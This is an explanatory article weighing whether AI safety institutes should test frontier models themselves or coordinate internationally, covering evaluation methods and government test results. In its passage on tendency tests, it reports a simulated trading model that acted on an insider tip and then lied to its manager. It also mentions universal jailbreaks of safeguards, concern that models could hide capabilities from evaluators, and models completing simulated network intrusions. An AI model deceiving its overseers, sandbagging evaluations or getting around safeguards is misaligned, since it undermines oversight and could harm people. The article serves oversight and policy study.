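# Should AI safety institutes test frontier models themselves or focus on international coordination?

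## What AI safety institutes are and what the choice involves

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and by 2026 about ten governments had one. The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. An institute can test these models itself for its own government (domestic evaluation). It can also work with foreign counterparts on shared methods, joint tests, exchange of results and common standards (international coordination). Most institutes do some of both, but they have few specialists, so the choice is about which to prioritize.

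### Why governments founded them

In 2023 almost all testing of the most capable models took place inside the companies that built them. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued against relying on this in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the first global AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. He said that the companies were competing to build the best models quickest, so nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) added that national security tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers can judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work only if they know what works, and states share that knowledge with few people.

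Sunak also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something the government did not yet fully understand. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Safety Institute, recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the British science ministry had only one AI researcher in June 2023. An institute would give ministers staff who could examine a model directly, and setting one up required no new law.

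At Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 signatories, by the AI Safety Institute's count, agreed that AI poses significant risks. They included the United States, China and the European Union. A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, without China, then discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, reports that the governments planned to invest in their own capacity to test models before and after release. They also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be used, and to work towards shared methods and, in due course, shared standards. The participants did not rank these tasks, but Britain put testing first for its own institute, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

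*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report by the think tank IAPS, found that the early institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI (not AI in general) and no regulatory powers. According to its founding paper, the British institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions, and does not certify any system as safe. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which does similar technical work but can also demand information from companies and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

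Without legal powers, an institute depends on the goodwill of the companies whose products it examines. IAPS noted that some critics worried this close relationship with companies, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. They also feared that the institutes would duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, or specialise so narrowly that they neglected issues such as fairness.

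Both the British and American institutes have changed names. The British body, UK AISI, grew out of a government research team called the Frontier AI Taskforce and opened on 2 November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The American body is part of NIST, the US standards agency. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence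 (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order didn't change the legal definition, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. "The US center" is the simplest way to refer to the American body under all three names.

UK AISI's work changed somewhat when it was renamed, although Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed it, said it would not. The announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a year earlier the institute had published a test for bias. The AI Safety Institute's account of its approach to evaluations (2024) describes how staff asked a model for career advice on behalf of an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13%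 of the time when they were less affluent.

### How one evaluation runs

To evaluate a model, an institute first needs access to it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, anyone with enough computing power can download it. For any other model, the developer has to agree to give access. Access before release, called pre-deployment access, usually depends on a voluntary agreement, under which the developer has no legal duty to cooperate. Testers may only be able to send questions and read answers, as a customer would, or they may be able to look inside the model. In May 2026 the US center, then called CAISI, said that developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards, which stop a model from helping with harmful requests, can hide what the model is able to do.

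Next the institute chooses which models and risks to examine. UK AISI said in February 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model. It selected those it thought most likely to be dangerous, based on how much computing power was used to train them and how widely available they would be. Its early agenda covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, and systems that act with little supervision. The US center concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The choice of risks determines which outside experts the institute needs.

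The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows the best the model can do. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with a search tool, a better prompt or twenty attempts. Testers who do too little elicitation will report that a danger is absent when they have only failed to find it. The UK government's founding paper for its institute listed this underestimation among the problems the institute should research. Elicitation is slow, skilled work, and the quality of an evaluation depends heavily on it.

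The institute now runs the tasks. UK AISI described four techniques in 2024:

- automated question sets, which are broad but shallow and point to where a closer look is worthwhile;
- red-teaming, in which experts spend time with the model probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards;
- uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps a person do something harmful compared with existing tools such as web search;
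- agent tests, in which the model pursues a goal over many steps, using a web browser or other software.

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer. For longer answers or sequences of actions, the institute needs human experts or a second AI model, called a judge model, to grade the work. One recent test, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US center. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it in 2026, and they were generally right about half the time, with the best reaching roughly 67%. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them would score well even without the ability they test.

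Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer and the government. UK AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and the developer decides whether to change or delay the model. Ministers and security officials get an assessment of the risk. In the United States, specialists from several agencies may take part in the testing and comment through a joint taskforce. The public sees only some of the results, because some details are commercial secrets and others would help an attacker.

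### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

A capability test measures what a model can do. UK AISI's early staff put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The figures are old, but this test design is still common. Such a result does not show that anyone is in danger, because making a weapon takes more than knowing microbiology. Uplift studies try to measure whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, but they cost much more.

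A test of safeguards measures how hard it is to access a capability that the developer has tried to block. Before the Bletchley summit, UK AISI's predecessor worked with the company Faculty AI on attacks against the chatbots available at the time. Basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. DualChem measures both capability and safeguards. The accuracy of the models' answers reflects their capability, while whether they answer at all reflects their safeguards. Scale found that the models usually answered even the questions they had themselves identified as potentially dangerous.

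A test of tendencies measures what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In a demonstration for the summit, Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, set up a model as a share trader at a struggling fictional company, told it that insider trading was illegal, and had a simulated colleague give it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. UK AISI cautioned that this was a single example in a simulated setting and did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use. That caution applies widely to tests of tendencies, because behaviour in an invented office may not carry over to a real one, while a chemistry score means roughly the same thing wherever the model is running.

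### What "domestic" means

The word describes who runs the test, regardless of where the model comes from. The Bletchley record referred to governments seeing to the testing of models "developed within their countries", but it also preserved the right of other governments to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory. Britain has relied heavily on that right. Most of the models that UK AISI tests are American, and Kyle told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

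The US center has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It did not need anyone in China to agree because both are open-weight. Britain, however, needs the consent of American companies to test their unreleased models, so even an institute devoted wholly to its own testing has to maintain relationships abroad.

### What coordination consists of

Comparing methods is the most modest part of international coordination. Two institutes can test the same model for the same risk and get different scores because one allowed more attempts or supplied better tools. Until they compare procedures, neither can tell whether their scores are comparable. Joint testing goes further, with staff from both institutes working on one model. According to NIST, the British and American institutes have jointly tested a model before its release.

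Exchanging results is often harder, though it sounds simpler. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that findings about a model can be commercially sensitive or bear on national security, and that institutes work under different legal mandates. A British official may have no right to share a result that a Canadian colleague would find useful.

Institutes also draft guidance for other testers. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about running uplift studies. An institute can do this work alone, and it counts as coordination only when foreign counterparts help write the text or adopt it. The remaining activity is convening. UK AISI housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Network, which has ten members, began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety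 Institutes and now has a new name and a list of agreed testing practices.

Governments do not all want the same thing from this work. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the US Department of Commerce promised to "align and coordinate" with allied institutes. The current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of international standards. Officials with this mandate can still attend meetings and compare methods in good faith, but agreeing on common rules is no longer the obvious aim.

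### The choice

The choice is whether an institute should use additional evaluators, computing time and requests to developers for testing frontier models or for international coordination. Nobody seriously proposes that an institute should do only one of the two.

Staff are the tightest constraint. Even UK AISI, with over 100 technical staff as of October 2026, has to recruit against companies that pay far more. Computing power limits how many models an institute can test and how thoroughly. Access is also scarce, because developers preparing a release give outsiders limited time. Senior officials have limited attention for a small technical body, and they can use it to press companies for access or to negotiate with other governments. In October 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the Trump administration was planning to move three of the US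 center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems within the US government, specifically with the Commerce Department.

An institute has broadly three options. It can mainly test, examining each important model as it comes out and giving foreign counterparts whatever results it is allowed to share. It can mainly convene, keeping a smaller technical staff, organising joint exercises, drafting common methods, and getting most of its knowledge of particular models from others. Or several countries can divide the work. The OECD essay suggests specialising by region or by subject, so that one institute might take cyberattacks and another biology. Each would then rely on a partner's results instead of running its own full test. That could avoid much duplicated effort, but only if partners can legally share their findings and are competent enough for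 others to trust those findings.

Scheduling complicates all three. A developer decides when to release a model, so pre-release testing has to fit into the weeks the developer allows, whereas a joint exercise can nearly always wait another month. When the same people do both, they will probably put off coordination unless someone has set aside their time for it.

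## The arguments for testing, for convening and for dividing the work

*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a private workshop suggested that institutes evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers. The experts thought a network of institutes might coordinate all three internationally. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, said that research, testing and guidance reinforce each other, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The disagreement is about which work institutes should do first.

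### The case for testing

The argument for putting testing first is that governments need knowledge about frontier models that does not come from the companies selling them. Some of that knowledge depends on national security expertise and secrets, which a country cannot share with nine other countries. Companies and foreign governments listen to an institute only if its technical work is good. On this view, an institute should spend any additional time on its own tests, because its other work, including diplomacy, draws on what it learns from them.

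The British government comes close to this view. In October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. The American version puts more emphasis on competition. In a 2025 statement, the US Department of Commerce told the US center to assess the AI systems of the United States and its adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and judge the state of international AI competition. The US government could hardly ask a foreign partner to judge that competition for it.

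One objection is that the knowledge is not very independent if the developer decides whether the test happens. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) raise this about UK AISI in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They think the institute has been highly effective, but it cannot compel companies to share models and can no longer count on privileged access after a White House request interrupted that access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. They want it to put more effort into other work, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and researching ways to verify what AI agents do.

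Supporters of testing have two partial replies. An institute that loses early access can still test open-weight models and models already on sale, though by then the public is using them. Parliament could also make testing compulsory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill would do so in Britain, but no such law had passed by early 2026. Even with a law, Britain would probably struggle to obtain an unreleased model from an American company if the US government objected.

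Other critics doubt the tests themselves. IAPS reports the view that developers can game benchmarks and red-teaming, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a bank. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that compulsory testing would not be enough if a model could conceal its capabilities from the evaluators. These problems are serious, but they give no reason to prefer convening, because agreement among institutes does not make a test harder to game.

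The argument from secrecy is partly right. Only authorised government bodies may run certain national security tests, as *AI Safety Institutes* observes, but much of an institute's work involves no secrets, and governments share some secrets with close allies. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that institutes share sensitive test methods only where their countries already exchange intelligence, and share other methods across the whole Network. Britain and Canada adopted a similar approach in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says that sensitive reports will go through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Secrecy is therefore a reason for countries with the relevant expertise to test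 for chemical, biological and cyber risks themselves, but not a reason for governments without it to set up testing teams.

Some AI companies' accounts support the claim that competent institutes are listened to. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that some companies told the think tank they chose to work with UK AISI more because it did the best work than because it was first. The briefing calls this evidence anecdotal, and companies have reasons to flatter a body that advises ministers on regulation.

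Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, is better evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They had to spend time learning it, so they probably found it useful. An institute with no testing practice of its own would have struggled to build it.

Still, the 2026 interruption happened to the institute with perhaps the best technical reputation. Competence seems to win over engineers and companies more reliably than it wins over a foreign government with other priorities.

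The case for testing also depends on an institute's budget. According to CSIS, in late 2024 UK AISI had about £50 million a year, while most members of the Network had around $10 million, and the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. A team of that size can test only a few models well. Testing first is good advice for Britain and the United States, but it is much less clear what the eighth or ninth institute would gain from it.

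### The case for convening

Those who favor convening argue that the risks cross borders. A model that helps someone in one country plan a cyberattack can do harm in any other. Most countries host no frontier developer, so they depend heavily on what others discover and what governments agree. And if ten institutes each test in their own way, developers face ten sets of demands and nobody can compare the results. On this view, an institute should spend any additional time on common methods, joint exercises and shared standards.

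Much of the writing supporting this position dates from the months before the Network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, when the American government was leading the effort. *Safer together*, an essay by the think tank The Future Society, describes a hypothetical security breach in one region that sets off failures elsewhere through a globally integrated AI system. It recommends that institutes agree beforehand on how to share data, test jointly and contact each other in an emergency. Narayan, whose institute depends heavily on testing, also said in October 2026 that the risks cross borders and require international cooperation.

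A risk that crosses borders can sometimes be dealt with in one place. If UK AISI finds a weakness in a model that runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer fixes it, users in every country are safer without international coordination. With open-weight models, a fix may not reach every user, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A single institute can also help less easily after something has gone wrong, when governments need to warn each other quickly and mean the same thing by an "incident". The fact that risks cross borders therefore supports preparing for emergencies together more clearly than it supports running every test together.

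Few countries have a frontier AI developer, and sources disagree about which ones do. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as home to no major AI developer. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, treats both Britain and the United States as having frontier companies. The sources probably differ over how to count Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Most other members of the Network have weaker ties to the companies than Britain does. Adan, Guest and Araujo argue that sharing test results would keep such countries informed even if only a few institutes had access to the models.

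A country can be told about test results without being able to check them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the published records of the Network's three joint exercises and of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. In each joint exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise, but the records don't show Kenya running a model. They don't show Canada running one either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles. African projects that controlled the design of their tests were at most partly independent when someone else controlled the computing power and access to models. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they define independence.

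They propose giving each participant direct access to the models and letting it lead part of the exercise. That would answer the objection but make convening more expensive, because participants would need computing power and people who can run tests. Convening was supposed to spare smaller countries those expenses.

#### Ten tests and ten answers

The argument about the burden on developers has the widest support. CSIS says that making companies prove a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions would be highly inefficient and often prohibitively costly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will prefer some harmonisation between institutes. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that standardised tests would make it cheaper for new firms to enter the market.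 Large developers would benefit from harmonisation too, and Microsoft helped pay for the CSIS report.

For now, though, this burden is mostly hypothetical. Few institutes test frontier models before release, and companies can refuse tests by those that rely on voluntary agreements. Ten sets of tests would become a serious expense if many governments made them a condition of sale. That is a real possibility, since the EU already has legal powers, but a developer in 2026 does not face ten compulsory sets of tests. Thurnherr also warns that developers could move to whichever country has the weakest standards, but they have little reason to move unless the standards are binding.

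Test results are already hard to compare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that testers may reach different conclusions about the same model because they classify risks differently or use different benchmarks and red-team tasks.

CSIS argues that common measurements would not commit countries to common rules, a concern some officials might have. It compares AI to cars and aircraft, where governments can use the same scale but require different levels of safety. Adan, Guest and Araujo similarly want the Network to build agreement on technical practices and leave each government to decide how much risk to accept. This seems right, and it makes convening more modest and more achievable than the phrase "global standards" suggests.

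#### Whether the partners want it

Convening takes staff time and perhaps money, as CSIS admits, and the few officials who understand AI safety must also attend to the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and the international standards bodies. CSIS recommended that the Network begin with a small number of specific projects. Convening is worthwhile only if the other members want common methods, and there are doubts about whether the United States, the most important member, does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (October 2026) reports that President Trump rejected technology executives' calls for a coordinated global approach to regulating the industry.

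One argument for American participation still applies after the change of government. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that the EU's AI Office would write rules for frontier developers, nearly all of them American, and that the Network gave the US government direct contact with the people writing those rules. An administration that wants to protect American companies from foreign regulation has the same reason to attend.

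Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has described the British as "honest brokers" between nations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI suits this role because it has skilled staff and belongs to neither AI superpower. But the chance to study unreleased models is probably one reason good researchers accept a civil service salary. If Britain gave up much of its testing to become a better broker, it might lose some of the skilled staff it needs for the role.

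### The case for dividing the work

A third group of writers thinks that institutes should stop duplicating one another's work. IAPS wrote in 2024 that each institute was mainly running general evaluations that were not specific to its country, and that adding more such institutes would plausibly bring diminishing returns. Experts are scarce and countries have different strengths, so specialised institutes could cover more risks with the same people if they trusted one another's work and could exchange it securely.

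Proposals for dividing the work vary widely. IAPS proposes that Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the supply of computer chips, work on governing computing power. Britain and Canada would concentrate on research, and the EU and Brazil on regulation. Groups of smaller countries could share a regional institute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a possible division by research topic, with one institute studying the inner workings of models and another studying how much models help people acquire biological skills.

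*Safer together* goes further and proposes mutual recognition, under which every institute would accept a test done by any other. This is a form of reliance, in which an authority uses another's result instead of running its own full test. Aviation and medicines regulators already practise reliance.

CSIS thought in 2024 that it was too early to assign specialities, because most institutes were only months old and some did not yet exist. That objection has weakened with time. The more lasting difficulty is that the results partners most need are the ones an institute is least able to share. Thurnherr sorts information into three groups:

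- An institute can share its organisational lessons, testing standards, software and definitions of incidents by default.
- It should decide case by case about detailed test methods, unfinished research and the results of tests on released models.
- It should keep unreleased models, and results obtained before release, away from the full Network, though it might share them with a trusted ally.

If institutes divide the work, one that leaves biology testing to a partner needs the partner's findings before the model reaches its country's citizens. Those findings are in the most restricted group. They become easier to share a month after release, but by then they are less useful.

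Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that companies may be less willing to make voluntary agreements with an institute if they know that it will pass on the test results. A company might accept a confidential test by a research body in London but refuse the same test if the findings could reach a regulator in Brussels. IAPS raises a similar question about how information would move between an institute that only does research and one inside a regulator. It suggests tiers of membership, in which core members would see the most information and accept limits on their own freedom in return. A small core looks workable, but dividing the work among all ten members looks much harder.

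The British and Canadian governments are well placed to try dividing the work. Their renewed partnership combines British testing with Canadian research, and they have promised compatible standards so that each country can recognise the other's security practices. Yet more than two years after their first agreement on AI safety, they were still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office does not mention either institute dropping a test because the other has done it.

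Dependence also carries a political risk. The Future Society favours specialisation, but it cautions in *Safer together* that diplomatic tension could end cooperation and leave an institute without something critical. When reporters asked Narayan how long Britain's restored access would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The same applies to relying on someone else's tests. If cooperation ends, an institute that has closed its cyber team cannot rebuild it in the few weeks before a release.

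### Duplication and shared blind spots

Duplicated work can be wasteful, but a second team may also catch what the first one missed. IAPS makes this point about institutions in general. Thurnherr warns that avoiding all duplication could produce a research "monoculture", and adds that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose a model has many flaws, and any given test method misses 30% of them no matter how often someone repeats it. For instance, a method that uses only English prompts might never reveal a flaw that appears only in Hindi. Suppose also that one test by one institute has a 40% chance of finding each flaw its method can detect. A single institute that tests once would then find, on average, 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, of all the flaws.

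Now let several institutes test the model. Call the blind share b, the chance of finding a visible flaw p, and the number of institutes n. If all of them use the same method, they find on average this share of the flaws:

(1 − b)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

The expression (1 − p)^n is the chance that every institute misses a flaw that the method can reveal. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one institute finds the flaw. The factor (1 − b) is there because no number of repetitions will reveal a flaw in the shared blind spot.

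If each institute uses its own method, and the blind spots are independent of each other, the share is:

1 − (1 − (1 − b)p)^n

Here each institute has a (1 − b)p, or 28%, chance of finding a given flaw, and the flaw goes undetected only if every institute independently misses it.

| Number of institutes | Flaws found with one shared method | Flaws found with independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
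| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 45% | 48% |
| 3 | 55% | 63% |
| 10 | 70% | 96% |

The difference between using one shared method and using separate methods is small with two or three institutes but large with ten. Institutes that share a method can never find more than 70% of the problems, while each additional institute with its own method finds some that the others missed.

A shared method might also be a better method, since institutes would pool what they know about testing. With three institutes, the shared method does as well as separate methods if pooling raises the chance of finding a visible flaw from 40% to about 53%. With ten institutes, no increase in that chance is enough by itself, and the shared method would also need a smaller blind spot.

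The same arithmetic applies to dividing the work. Suppose three institutes each have time for three tests, and there are three areas of risk. If every institute tests every area once in its own way, together they find 63% of the flaws. If each takes one area and tests it three times with one method, they find 55%. Specialisation is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the testers better. An improvement from 40% to 53% seems achievable for a team that works only on biology, so the case for specialising is still plausible, but it can't rest on saving effort alone.

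Common methods make scores comparable across institutes, an advantage the table does not show. When two institutes use the same procedure on two models and the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the models probably differ. If the procedures differ too, nobody can tell whether the models or the procedures caused the gap. But a shared procedure also gives every institute the same blind spot, so ten matching results can be much weaker confirmation than they seem.

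The example leaves out cost, although ten tests require far more staff and computing power than one. It treats all institutes as equally skilled, when in practice a weak institute may find nothing that a strong one missed. It also counts a trivial flaw the same as a catastrophic one, includes no false alarms, and assumes that someone acts on the findings.

The assumption that blind spots are independent is also idealised, because institutes that use the same software and read the same research will tend to overlook the same things. The true figure therefore probably lies between the two columns. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues describe such a weakness in the joint exercise on AI agents, where the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Every institute that relied on those judges would have had the same weakness in its results.

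Institutes could run a small common set of tests for comparison and spend the rest of their time looking for problems with their own methods. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends balancing standardisation with adaptation to different languages, cultures and uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* asks for ways to compare test conditions and the presentation of results, which would not require identical tests. If institutes recorded how many attempts they allowed and which tools they supplied, others could interpret an unfamiliar test without having to copy it.

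### Predictions that could settle the argument

The three positions imply different results from institutes' work. If testing deserves priority, government testers should regularly find serious flaws that developers missed, especially where the state has secret expertise, and developers should change their models as a result. Institutes' access to models should also depend on the quality of their technical work. It would count against this position if government tests mostly found what companies already knew, or if access depended on diplomatic relations.

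If the case for convening is right, institutes that test the same model should get noticeably different results because their procedures differ, and the gap should narrow once they agree on a procedure. The agreed methods should also be adopted outside the Network, in company practice, formal standards or law. If only the people who wrote the methods use them, the time would have been better spent on testing.

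The argument for dividing the work depends on the most demanding prediction, that an institute will skip a test because a partner has already done it and will act on the partner's result. The exchange of results would also have to survive a political quarrel. This position directly contradicts the argument for duplication on one point, because if specialisation is efficient, a second institute that tests a model in an area its partner has already covered should find little new. If second tests keep finding serious flaws that the first tests missed, institutes have good reason to keep duplicating some of each other's work.

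## What government tests of frontier models have found

UK AISI and the US center have published the fullest results of government testing. Most of the evidence in this section is about hacking because it has the longest public record.

### British results up to December 2025

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests on more than 30 frontier models. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. By 2025 they succeeded 50% of the time on average. That year a model also completed expert-level tasks for the first time, which usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model normally attempted each task ten times, so a few lucky attempts cannot explain the rise.

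In a biology uplift study, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, a task well short of carrying them out. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions of those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 34% of the AI group would have.

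UK AISI also found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it tested, meaning an attack that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. But more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public hacking competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The amount of work the developer had put into the model's defences mattered most.

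No single developer could easily have produced these findings. Companies mostly publish tests of their own models, whereas UK AISI gave the same tasks to competing models over several years and found weaknesses that remained after the developers' own checks. But it did not name the models or companies in the published results, so a hospital choosing a chatbot could not tell which one had failed in ten minutes. It also withheld the details of its most sensitive tasks, so outsiders cannot check whether a government's secret expertise helps with the tasks where it should help most.

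### A simulated company network

Some of UK AISI's tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into over many steps. In December 2025, models usually failed after the early stages. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

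*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. UK AISI had reported in April that Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

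In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant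 a way in. The model's goal was to take administrative control of the research part of the network.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

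Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about the model's performance on this network, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, which these runs did not test.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes:

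- The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off.
- Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them.
- The testers had switched off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The computers lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike those of most companies.

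A misconfigured router also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, although they still had no login credentials. The models in effect started as an attacker who had already got inside, so the result is better evidence of what they can do after a break-in than of whether they can break in. It still shows a large improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. UK AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the next version of the network.

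OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* had already warned the public about Astra in August 2026, saying that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level of greatest concern in its own safety framework. In September OpenAI reported that Astra's safeguards refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's tests added evidence, from testers who do not sell the models, of how the models performed against a defended network and what an attack would cost.

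The NCSC acted on the result at once, advising organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up and urged organisations to reassess their defences. He also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

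UK AISI was much more open about Zero Energy than it had been in 2025, naming the models and publishing a technical report on the test. Outsiders still cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version without cyber safeguards. The results also came late for anyone deciding whether to use GPT-6 Astra. The institute had tested that model before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, but did not publish the Zero Energy results until at least two months after the release.

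### Testing models that anyone can download

In April 2026 the US center, then called CAISI, ran the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers. The center did not have to ask the developer, DeepSeek, for permission or send it the test questions.

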